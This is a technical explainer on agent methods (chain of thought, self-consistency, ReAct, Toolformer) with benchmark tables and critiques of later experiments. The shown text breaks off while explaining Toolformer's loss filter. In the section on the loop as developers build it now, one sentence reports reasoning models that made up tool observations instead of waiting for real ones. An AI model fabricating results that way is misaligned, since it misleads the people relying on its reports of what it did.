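# ReAct, Toolformer, Tree of Thoughts and related agent methods: how they work, what they improved and where simpler inference does as well

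## What the methods add, and the simple baselines to beat

ReAct, Toolformer and Tree of Thoughts are three methods for getting a language model to solve problems it gets wrong when asked directly. Researchers at Princeton, Google and Meta published them between October 2022 and May 2023. ReAct alternates the model's written reasoning with actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. Toolformer trains a model to call outside software while generating text, and Tree of Thoughts searches over partial solutions. Each method requires extra training, generated text or engineering time, so a gain is hard to judge without knowing what a simpler method would have scored. Simpler methods were already good in 2022 and have improved a great deal since.

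### The vocabulary

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each token, a word or part of a word, is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a token, appending it and estimating again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the estimated probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

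A prompt is the text that a model starts from. It can be a bare question or include instructions and exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. A prompt with exemplars is called "few-shot", and one without them is called "zero-shot".

A tool call is text the model writes that makes other software run. In an example from *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), the model is partway through a sentence about a test that 400 of 1,400 participants passed. It writes Calculator(400 / 1400), the calculator returns 0.29, and the model continues with "29%". The text a tool returns is called an observation.

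An agent is a model run in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a policy. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains all the observations and actions so far.

The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up its scaffold, or harness. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as the layer that connects the model with its environment and structures its reasoning and planning. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists five usual components: an instruction to plan, a tool interface, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt for self-criticism after each step. Switching each component on or off gives 32 possible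 scaffolds, and rewording the prompts gives more. A result reported for "agents" therefore usually comes from one scaffold around one model.

### One question, three ways

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a model's answers to one arithmetic question under two prompts. A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more, and the model has to work out how many it has now. One prompt contains an example about tennis balls that gives only the final number. The model also gives only a number, 27, which is wrong. The other prompt contains the same example with the working written out, and the model writes out its own working and gets the right answer: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

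Direct prompting asks a model for only the answer. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. If five chains on the apple problem end in 9, 9, 27, 9 and 3, the last because it leaves out the new apples, the method returns 9.

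A single chain had already solved that question, but Wang and colleagues also print one that it got wrong. Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The greedy chain from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The method assumes that correct chains tend to agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do.

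*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact notation for these methods. Let x be the question, y the answer, z₁, …, zₙ the steps of a chain, and p the model's probabilities under the given prompt.

- Direct prompting: draw y from p(y | x).
- Chain of thought: draw each step zᵢ from p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁), then draw y from p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ).
- Self-consistency: draw k independent chains with answers y⁽¹⁾, …, y⁽ᵏ⁾, and return the y that maximises the count #{i : y⁽ⁱ⁾ = y}.

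In practice the model writes the chain and the answer in one continuous output, and the method doesn't define where one step ends and the next begins.

These small changes had large effects on accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems like the two above. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) collected PaLM-540B's scores under several prompts, including their own, which has no examples and just adds "Let's think step by step".

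| Prompt | Single answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, zero-shot | 12.5% | – |
| Direct, few-shot | 17.9% | – |
| "Let's think step by step", zero-shot | 43.0% | 70.1% |
| Chain of thought, few-shot | 56.9% | 74.4% |

The same model went from 18% with direct prompting to 74% with a majority vote, using no tools, search or training. A new method with a reported score of 60% on this test is therefore much better than direct prompting but worse than a majority vote.

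Writing out the steps seems to help because of what the steps contain and because they come before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. To check whether the model just benefits from producing more tokens, they had it print a row of dots in place of the reasoning. To check whether the exemplars merely help it retrieve relevant facts, they moved the reasoning to after the answer. In both cases, accuracy stayed near the direct-prompting level.

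In those 2022 experiments, the gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but nonsensical reasoning and did worse than with direct prompting. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that threshold has since fallen, partly because developers now fine-tune models on chains of thought. The gains also depend on the task. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports consistent gains in mathematics and symbolic puzzles and little or none on many other tasks. Kojima and colleagues had already found that their added sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

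### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sampled chain is right with probability p, independently of the others. Five chains return the right answer when at least three of them are right:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which sum to about 0.68. For p = 0.4 they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which sum to about 0.32. With 25 chains the sums become roughly 0.85 and 0.15. Voting favors the answer the model already gives more often, so when that answer is wrong, more samples make the result worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists steady improvement with the number of samples as a property of self-consistency, which overstates the benefit for yes-or-no questions.

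The same guide is right that 0.5 is no longer the dividing line once there are more than two possible answers. With enough samples, the correct answer wins the vote if it is the model's single most frequent answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong numbers, at 10% each, the correct answer wins, but if the other 70% all falls on one wrong number, that number wins.

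This doesn't apply directly to benchmark scores, because p is the chance of answering a single question correctly, not the average over a test. A model that scores 60% on a set of yes-or-no questions might have a 0.6 chance on each one, in which case five votes would raise its score to 68%. Or it might always get the same 60% right and the rest wrong, in which case voting would add nothing. The average score is the same in both cases, so finding out whether voting helps requires running it.

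Voting also needs answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters; two essays or software patches almost never will. It also multiplies the compute needed, and the 74.4% above took 40 chains per question. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10, since accuracy levels off quickly in most of their tests. They also found that the share of chains agreeing with the winning answer correlates with accuracy, so it can serve as a rough measure of confidence.

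### The gaps that remained

Wei and colleagues read 50 chains in which LaMDA, an earlier Google model, had reached a wrong answer on GSM8K. Just under half were correct except for a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The rest reflected a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. Taking a majority vote over several sampled answers can correct occasional slips but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

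ReAct lets a model look things up between thoughts, which gives it a chance to catch its own factual errors. A chain of thought alone has no contact with the outside world, as Yao, Zhao and colleagues pointed out, so a model can invent a fact early on and then reason correctly from it. Toolformer was aimed at models that could write passable prose but did badly at arithmetic and factual lookup, which much smaller programs handle well. These models also had no way of knowing recent news or the date.

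Tree of Thoughts addresses a different problem, which is that a model commits to each step as it writes from left to right. Self-consistency samples many whole chains, but it doesn't compare alternative next steps, look ahead or go back to an earlier point within a chain. Tree of Thoughts adds a procedure that does all three.

ReAct and Toolformer give the model information or computation that it lacks. Tree of Thoughts, in its basic form, only has the same model generate more text about the same question. A majority vote over several answers does this too, so Tree of Thoughts should be compared with it. Tree of Thoughts could also become less useful if models learn to backtrack by themselves.

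### Reasoning models move the baseline

A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long chains of thought without special prompting. OpenAI released two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and described them as designed "to spend more time thinking before they respond" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

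The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe a few months later. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a base model and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. For each problem the model sampled 16 outputs. A simple program rewarded each output for a correct final answer and for the required layout, with no grade for the reasoning in between. Training then compared each output with its own group. If output i earned reward rᵢ, its advantage was

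Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the update made outputs with a positive advantage more likely. As training went on, the outputs grew longer and began to contain checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches, along with a sudden rise in the word "wait". Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, climbed from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 samples raised it again, to 86.7%, so self-consistency still had something to add on top of a reasoning model.

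Asking a reasoning model to think step by step is mostly redundant. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested several models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. The instruction improved o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1% but made Gemini Flash 2.5 worse by 3.3%, and responses took 20 to 80% longer. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI tells developers to leave the instruction out. Guo and colleagues also found that few-shot prompts, which include examples, consistently lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance.

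That last point undermines a lot of published comparisons, because few-shot chain of thought is the traditional baseline for a new method. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem on GSM8K. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics, scored at most 74.2% with human-written exemplars and 83.8% when given only the problem. A new method that scored 80% there could report a gain of about six points over few-shot chain of thought, even though it did about four points worse than giving the model the problem alone.

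The evidence is less clear for the other two models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's text gives a best few-shot score of 83.4%, against 88.6% for the problem alone, but its results table includes a few-shot score of 87.6%, only one point lower than the problem alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, still benefited from prompting, scoring 67.3% on the problem alone and 81.4% with "Let's think step by step". These are small models tested on one easy benchmark, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large models. Reported scores can also depend heavily on how answers are extracted. With a single exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0% when a script searched for the answer in a fixed format and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt elicited the number.

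A fair baseline today is therefore to ask a reasoning model the question directly, and then to take a majority vote over several of its answers where the answers can match. Asking directly also uses compute more efficiently than fixed-size voting, because DeepSeek-R1 writes less on easy problems and more on hard ones, though Guo and colleagues admit that it sometimes overthinks the easy ones. The training did not supply outside information, and at release DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator.

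### The choices that follow

The methods differ widely in how much compute they need. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that chain of thought takes about 10 times as much compute to run as a direct answer, and Tree of Thoughts about 100 times. Toolformer added almost no compute per question but needed extra training, which took about 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model. These are rough figures for models that answered directly by default.

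The first question is whether the task requires a loop, in which the model must act and see a result before it can sensibly continue. If it does, the next choice is which tools the model gets and who decides when to call them. Search over partial solutions comes after that, and makes sense only if early mistakes do serious harm and there is a way to tell promising partial solutions from hopeless ones. Splitting the task into parts, perhaps with a separate agent for each, is a further step with its own overhead. The resulting design has to beat both asking the question directly and taking a majority vote over several answers, with the same number of tokens processed and generated per problem. Each stronger model calls for a new test, because a scaffold that made up for a weakness in one model may be an unnecessary burden on the next.

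## Letting a model reason and act in turn: ReAct

ReAct is a prompt format combined with a loop. The model writes a thought and an action, a program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Yao and colleagues tested it in 2022 on question answering, fact checking, a household game and online shopping. Any gain could come from the loop, which brings in outside information, or from the thoughts written inside it. Yao and colleagues credited both, based on their experiments. Later experiments on other models cast doubt on whether the thoughts help, and most of the debate about ReAct is over the thoughts.

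### A thought changes only the context

In the notation introduced earlier, an agent picks an action aₜ from a set A, given its context cₜ. ReAct enlarges that set. If L is the space of all possible text, the new set of actions is

Â = A ∪ L

An action from A, such as a search, touches the environment and returns an observation. An action from L is a thought. It leaves the environment alone and returns nothing, so its only effect is to lengthen the context:

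cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ) for âₜ in L

The model chooses its next action from the context, which includes its earlier thoughts, so a thought can still change later actions. The model might use a thought to split a goal into parts, recall common sense, pick the relevant sentence out of a search result or change the plan after a failed action.

Adding L also makes the choice much harder, because there is no limit to the sentences an agent could write. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, which already wrote sensible text, and left its weights unchanged. They gave it one to six examples, each a complete record of a person solving a similar task, with their thoughts written between the actions.

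The control code is short. It reads the model's output up to the end of an action, runs the action, pastes in the observation and calls the model again. It stops when the model issues a finishing action or reaches a step limit. The model has to process the whole record at every call, so input grows quickly. If the prompt has P tokens and each step adds s, then T steps require

TP + sT(T − 1)/2

tokens of input. With a 2,000-token prompt, 200 tokens per step and 30 steps, that is 147,000 tokens of input for 6,000 tokens of new material, unless the server stores its earlier computation.

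### One question, step by step

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The model received only the question and three commands. Search returns the first five sentences of a named page, or five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. Lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like a browser's find function. Finish submits an answer. Search engines of the time were much better than this, but Yao and colleagues wanted the model to find information through explicit reasoning.

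One of their exemplars uses a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. A condensed version of the record follows.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | A mountain-building episode in and around Colorado |
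| 2 | Nothing here about the eastern sector | Lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The elevation of the High Plains is needed | Search[High Plains] | The name covers two distinct regions |
| 4 | The American region is the right one | Search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That is the range | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | – |

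Writing the third action requires either the second observation or prior knowledge of the geology. The chain-of-thought exemplar for the same question has no lookup step and simply states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains.

The baselines came from the same records. Deleting the thoughts gave a prompt called Act, deleting the actions and observations gave chain of thought, and keeping only the question and answer gave direct prompting. All four prompts therefore contained the same example questions, so the choice of questions can't explain differences in their results.

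### Sparse thoughts in a simulated house

ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household chores by typing commands such as "go to fridge 1". A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. A thought before every command would make the record very long, so the exemplars here include only a few thoughts, and the model decides when to write one. The game answers each thought with "OK."

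Yao and colleagues show two attempts to put a clean knife on a countertop in a game. Without written thoughts, the model found a knife, carried it to another countertop and tried to clean it there with the sink, which had no effect. It then cycled through the same few commands and never went to the sink. With thoughts, it picked up the knife, wrote that it next needed to go to the sink and clean it, and did so. This run still searched poorly, passing several closed cabinets without opening any, but the written reminder kept the subtasks in order.

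### The scores on PaLM-540B

A HotpotQA answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. In FEVER, the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to do either.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 |
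| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Best supervised system at the time | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct with access to Wikipedia did worse than the same model answering directly without Wikipedia. On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points, but it beat self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several sampled answers, by only 0.5 points.

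The hybrids did better. In the first, the model samples n chains of thought and switches to ReAct if the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times, since weak agreement suggests that the model lacks the needed facts. In the second, the model starts with ReAct and falls back on self-consistency if it has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The best hybrid beat plain self-consistency by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 on FEVER. The hybrids also needed only three to five sampled chains to match self-consistency with 21 chains, although this comparison leaves out the tokens used in the ReAct runs.

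ReAct had larger gains on tasks that require acting. WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that fits a written request. ReAct bought a fully suitable item in 40.0% of 500 episodes, compared with 30.1% for Act, 29.1% for an agent trained on about a thousand human demonstrations, and 59.6% for human experts. One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips under $50. Act bought the first result, a hundred-pack of strawberry banana crisps for $85. ReAct compared three results in a thought, rejected two and bought the right one.

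ReAct's best success rate on ALFWorld was 71%, compared with bests of 45% for Act and 37% for BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert games per type of chore. The researchers recorded three example games per type of chore and formed six prompts from ordered pairs of them. Across those prompts, ReAct's success rate on the 134 test games ranged from 48% to 71% and averaged 57%. The researchers don't give an average for Act, but they report that ReAct's relative gain over it averaged 62%, which implies an Act average of roughly 35%. The averages better show what the thoughts added, and the difference is still big. Anyone using the method with a new prompt should have expected a success rate near 57%. BUTLER was also not the strongest trained agent available. A footnote in the paper mentions a fine-tuned GPT-2 that did much better, which the researchers left out because its training had covered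 all the types of chore together.

### How the runs failed

Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories and labeled them by hand to find out why ReAct scored lower than chain of thought on HotpotQA. The sample included 50 trajectories with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method.

| Outcome | Type | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Correct reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
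| Right answer | Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| Wrong answer | Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong answer | Search found nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Wrong answer | Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Wrong answer | Right, but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Invented facts account for more than half of the failures of chain of thought and none of ReAct's. In many of ReAct's failures, the model repeated its previous thoughts and actions and never got out of the loop. The authors suspected greedy decoding, which tends to produce the same continuation again. In other runs, a search returned nothing useful and the model couldn't find a better query.

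The coding also shows that the two-point gap on HotpotQA means little, because chain of thought more often reached the right answer from made-up facts. Counting only right answers with correct support gives about 25.8% for ReAct (0.94 × 27.4) and 25.3% for chain of thought (0.86 × 29.4), a tie given samples of 50. ReAct also got some answers right by luck. When asked which of two board games came out first, it found a district of Venice and a 2013 film, compared those, and named the right game.

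Exact matching also counted correct answers as failures when they were worded differently, and these made up more than a quarter of the failures in each column. Some reference answers had gone out of date. For one question about the size of a hotel, only ReAct found the current figure.

### Small models needed training

ReAct prompting worked badly on smaller models. On the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, it did worse on HotpotQA than direct prompting, chain of thought or Act. The authors attribute this to small models being unable to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

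The order reversed after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output, and ReAct became the best of the four formats. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached correct answers and trained the small models to reproduce them, then did the same for the other three formats. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter ReAct model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter one beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought gave much weaker results. Yao and colleagues think this is because those formats train a model to memorize facts, some of them false, while ReAct and Act train it to look facts up. This small experiment anticipated the later practice of training agents to reason and act in turn.

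### Moving, emptying and replacing the thoughts

A group at Arizona State University doubted that the thoughts did what the ReAct paper said. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati changed one feature of the exemplars at a time and reran ALFWorld on four models. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added WebShop, more models and a baseline without thoughts.

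They first gathered all the thoughts into one long thought at the start of each exemplar, so the model planned up front but still acted and received observations one step at a time. Next they changed the content. A placebo version replaced every thought with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and another version added failed actions to the exemplars. Finally, they changed how closely the exemplars resembled the task, by swapping object names for synonyms or taking one or both exemplars from a different type of chore.

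The table gives success rates in percent. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude Opus played 60.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (0613) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts (Act) | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
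| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms for objects | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| One exemplar from another chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance. They argue that the models do little reasoning and succeed by imitating prompt examples that closely resemble the task, a process they call approximate retrieval.

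The result on where to put the thinking is fairly strong. Three of the four models did better with all the thinking at the start, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain of 19 points is well beyond chance. Claude's drop of 6.6 points amounts to four games out of 60. At that sample size, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. The paper gives 40% to 60%, which would be right for 100 games.

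The result on the content of thoughts is weaker than the authors claim. GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude Opus did better with ReAct than with Act, and both did worse when placebos replaced the thoughts. Claude fell from 56.6% to 30%, a drop that is hard to attribute to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did worse with ReAct than with Act, and the placebo did not hurt their results. So the thoughts seem to have carried useful content for the models that gained from them. The version with failed actions is also weaker evidence than it appears, because its printed exemplar contains no thoughts. That makes it a variant of Act, so GPT-4's 60% should be compared with its 70% for Act.

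The most striking result in either paper is in the last row, where every model fell to 7% or below without a relevant exemplar. A prompt with six exemplars, one from each type of chore, did about as well as standard ReAct on the three models whose context windows could hold it, so one relevant exemplar was enough even among five irrelevant ones.

### How far the exemplar result reaches

Exemplar similarity can't explain the difference between ReAct and Act in the original paper. Yao and colleagues made both prompts from the same recorded games, so the exemplars were equally similar to the task, and PaLM still did far better with thoughts. They also tested a version whose thoughts could only restate the goal and the current subtask, leaving out where an object was likely to be and whether a subtask was complete. Its best prompt reached 53%, between Act's 45% and ReAct's 71%, so on PaLM the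 content of the thoughts mattered. In one anecdote, a person directly edited the thoughts in a failed game, deleting a false sentence from one and adding hints to another, and the model went on to succeed.

Few-shot prompting of these models was fragile in general, and ReAct was not alone in depending on its exemplars. When Bhambri and colleagues put all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 46.6%, but this fell to 10.4% when they took both exemplars from another chore.

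Some of the collapse probably comes from missing information about the game's commands. The prompt for the GPT models didn't list the valid commands, so the models could learn the wording only from the exemplars. In most of the mismatched pairs, the exemplars never show the command that the chore requires. For example, a model asked to examine something under a lamp saw only games about cleaning. But at least one model, GPT-3.5 Instruct, also failed to generalize when the exemplars showed every necessary command. It fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two there.

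The synonym test is flawed. Its printed exemplar contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", apparently because an automatic replacement changed "pen" to "ballpointpen" inside the word "open". "Potatoes" became "saucepanatoes" in the same way. A model that copied the exemplar exactly could not open a fridge, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall to 1.6% doesn't show that synonyms confused it.

Output format also affected scores. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every prompt because it added explanations to its commands and the game rejected them. The researchers used the same strict parser for every model. Claude also scored zero until they added an instruction to output only the action, but the same instruction lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1%. On WebShop, no model scored above 9% with any prompt, compared with PaLM's 40% in 2022. Bhambri and colleagues suggest this was because their randomly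 drawn requests had less in common with the exemplar. WebShop scores this low give little evidence about whether thoughts help or hurt.

They didn't test HotpotQA or FEVER, where the case for alternating is stronger. In the question about the Colorado orogeny, for example, each search depended on what the previous one had returned. In ALFWorld, a player can plan everything before the first move, because the chores follow a fixed pattern and nothing in the house moves by itself. The authors say their version with the thoughts up front depends on this.

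### Later models and prompts without exemplars

In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) tested ReAct with and without its thoughts on two ordinary models and two reasoning models. Each cell shows the success rate with thoughts, then without.

| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84 → 76 | 71 → 78 | 27 → 31 |
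| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 → 84 | 71 → 87 | 31 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84 → 80 | 78 → 71 | 44 → 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 89 → 95 | 76 → 89 | 31 → 44 |

Removing the thoughts raised the score in seven of twelve comparisons and lowered it in five. Each comparison covers only 55 tasks, so the scores changed by between one and nine tasks, and most of these changes could be noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without the prompted thoughts on all three benchmarks. It already reasons before answering, so prompting it for ReAct thoughts makes it repeat that work.

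A ReAct score can't be interpreted, or compared with one from another paper, without knowing the parser, the task sample and the scoring rule. With ReAct prompting, GPT-4o scored 89% on ALFWorld and 82% on WebShop in these tests, but 0% and 2% in those of Bhambri and colleagues. The 82% is also far above the 59.6% that human experts scored in the original paper, which suggests easier requests or more lenient scoring.

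Zhou and colleagues also removed the exemplars. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o fell from 89% to 5% and Llama from 84% to 11%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 60%, DeepSeek-R1 64% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71%. On HotpotQA, which has few commands and a simple format, no model lost more than one question in 55. These results support the Arizona State group's claim that ALFWorld success depended heavily on exemplars, but only for certain models and tasks. The reasoning models depended less on exemplars, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, came close to them.

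Other tests suggest that the kind of thought matters more than whether the model writes one. *ReflAct* (2025) found that acting without thoughts worked as well as ReAct, or slightly better, for stronger models such as GPT-4o. In a ReAct thought, the model often states its next action, which a strong model may not need to do. In ReflAct's own method, the model reflects at every step on its current state in relation to the goal. This beat both ReAct and acting alone on every model and task in the study. With Llama 3.1 8B, just stating the goal or the current state did worse than ReAct.

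More recent results also suggest that thoughts help with some parts of a job and not others. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), a system of agents solves abstract grid puzzles. One agent has a "think" tool, a scratchpad with no outside effect, which is a ReAct thought in the form of a tool call. Removing it cut the cost by 32% but lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%, a statistically reliable drop. Even without the scratchpad, the system did far better than plain chain of thought, which solved 30%, so most of its advantage came from dividing up the work and running code to check answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the scratchpad helped because of its structure or because it allowed more tokens of deliberation.

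*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus to think before each action while controlling an agent in a simulated physical space. Overall scores on perception and planning rose, but success on tasks that needed precise movement, such as alignment and navigation, fell significantly.

### The loop as developers build it now

By 2026 a developer no longer needs to write out example trajectories. Where researchers still use a ReAct prompt, it can be a short instruction like the baseline in *DeReAct* (2026), which asks for exactly one thought and one action per response. The one-action limit addresses a problem that Zhou and colleagues saw in reasoning models, which wrote several actions in advance and made up the observations instead of waiting for real ones. Control code can prevent this by cutting off the output after the first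 action.

Many current agents have no ReAct prompt at all. The developer supplies a list of tools, and a model trained for the purpose, largely by reinforcement learning, reasons between its tool calls without being told to. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes this as "interleaved thinking". A run is the sequence

(r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …, r_T, a_T, o_T)

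where rₜ is a stretch of reasoning, aₜ a tool call and oₜ its result. This is the same sequence as in the HotpotQA example, but here it comes from training. The report argues against doing all the reasoning before the first action, because the model then can't adapt to what it observes. That arrangement resembles the one that beat standard ReAct for three of the four models in the Arizona State experiments. The two positions are compatible if tasks differ in how much the observations change the plan, as a software bug does and a household chore in ALFWorld doesn't.

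A design choice that hardly came up in 2022 is whether to keep old reasoning in the context. A ReAct record keeps everything. With a reasoning model, the control code can discard the reasoning after each turn and pass on only the tool calls and results. Writing Hₜ for the history at step t and ⊕ for appending, the two options are

- keep the reasoning: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ (rₜ, aₜ) ⊕ oₜ
- drop the reasoning: Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ

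Without its earlier reasoning, the model has to work out its plan and partial conclusions again from the tool results. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that keeping the reasoning consistently improved results, most of all in long searches and software engineering, but gives no figures for the comparison. *DeepTool* (2026) tested both on a model trained to use tools and found that keeping the reasoning was better on all seven benchmarks. The model also needed a large enough token budget for thinking at each step.

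These findings fit the early ReAct results better than the placebo experiments do, since old thoughts could hardly help if their content made no difference. But the findings come from models trained to reason between actions, so they don't show that a thought prompted by an exemplar helps a model without that training. Keeping the reasoning also uses more input tokens, because s in the formula then includes every thought as well as every action and observation, and its contribution grows with the square of the number of steps.

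## Training a model to decide when to call a tool: Toolformer

A ReAct prompt shows a model how to use tools through examples that a person writes for each kind of task. Toolformer trains the model to use tools, so that it can run a search or a calculation when given only a question. Schick and colleagues wanted to avoid paying people to annotate thousands of texts, and they doubted that people would mark the right places, because what a person finds useful may differ from what a model finds useful. So they had the model insert tool calls into ordinary web pages, ran the calls, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict.

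The model was GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. It had five tools: a calculator for the four basic operations, a calendar that returns the date, a keyword search engine for Wikipedia, a translator into English, and a question-answering system.

### From a web page to a training example

For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt containing an instruction and a few examples of text containing calls to that tool, then added a passage for the model to annotate. They computed the probability that the model would start a call at each position in the passage, kept up to five positions where it exceeded 5%, and sampled up to five calls at each. Few passages suited the calculator or the translator, so for those two they removed the 5% minimum and sampled up to ten calls at each of up to 20 positions.

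Next they ran every call and checked whether its result helped. The check uses a weighted loss. If z is some text placed in front of the passage, the loss from position i onwards is

Lᵢ(z) = −Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), summed over j = i, …, n

The loss is low when the model gives the actual next tokens a high probability. The weights wₜ are proportional to max(0, 1 − 0.2t) and add up to 1, so they are 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 for the first five tokens. Later tokens have zero weight, so a call that helps predict only the tenth token doesn't lower the loss.

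The filter compares two values of this loss:

- L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
- L⁻ is the loss when z is empty or the loss when z contains the call without its result, whichever is lower.

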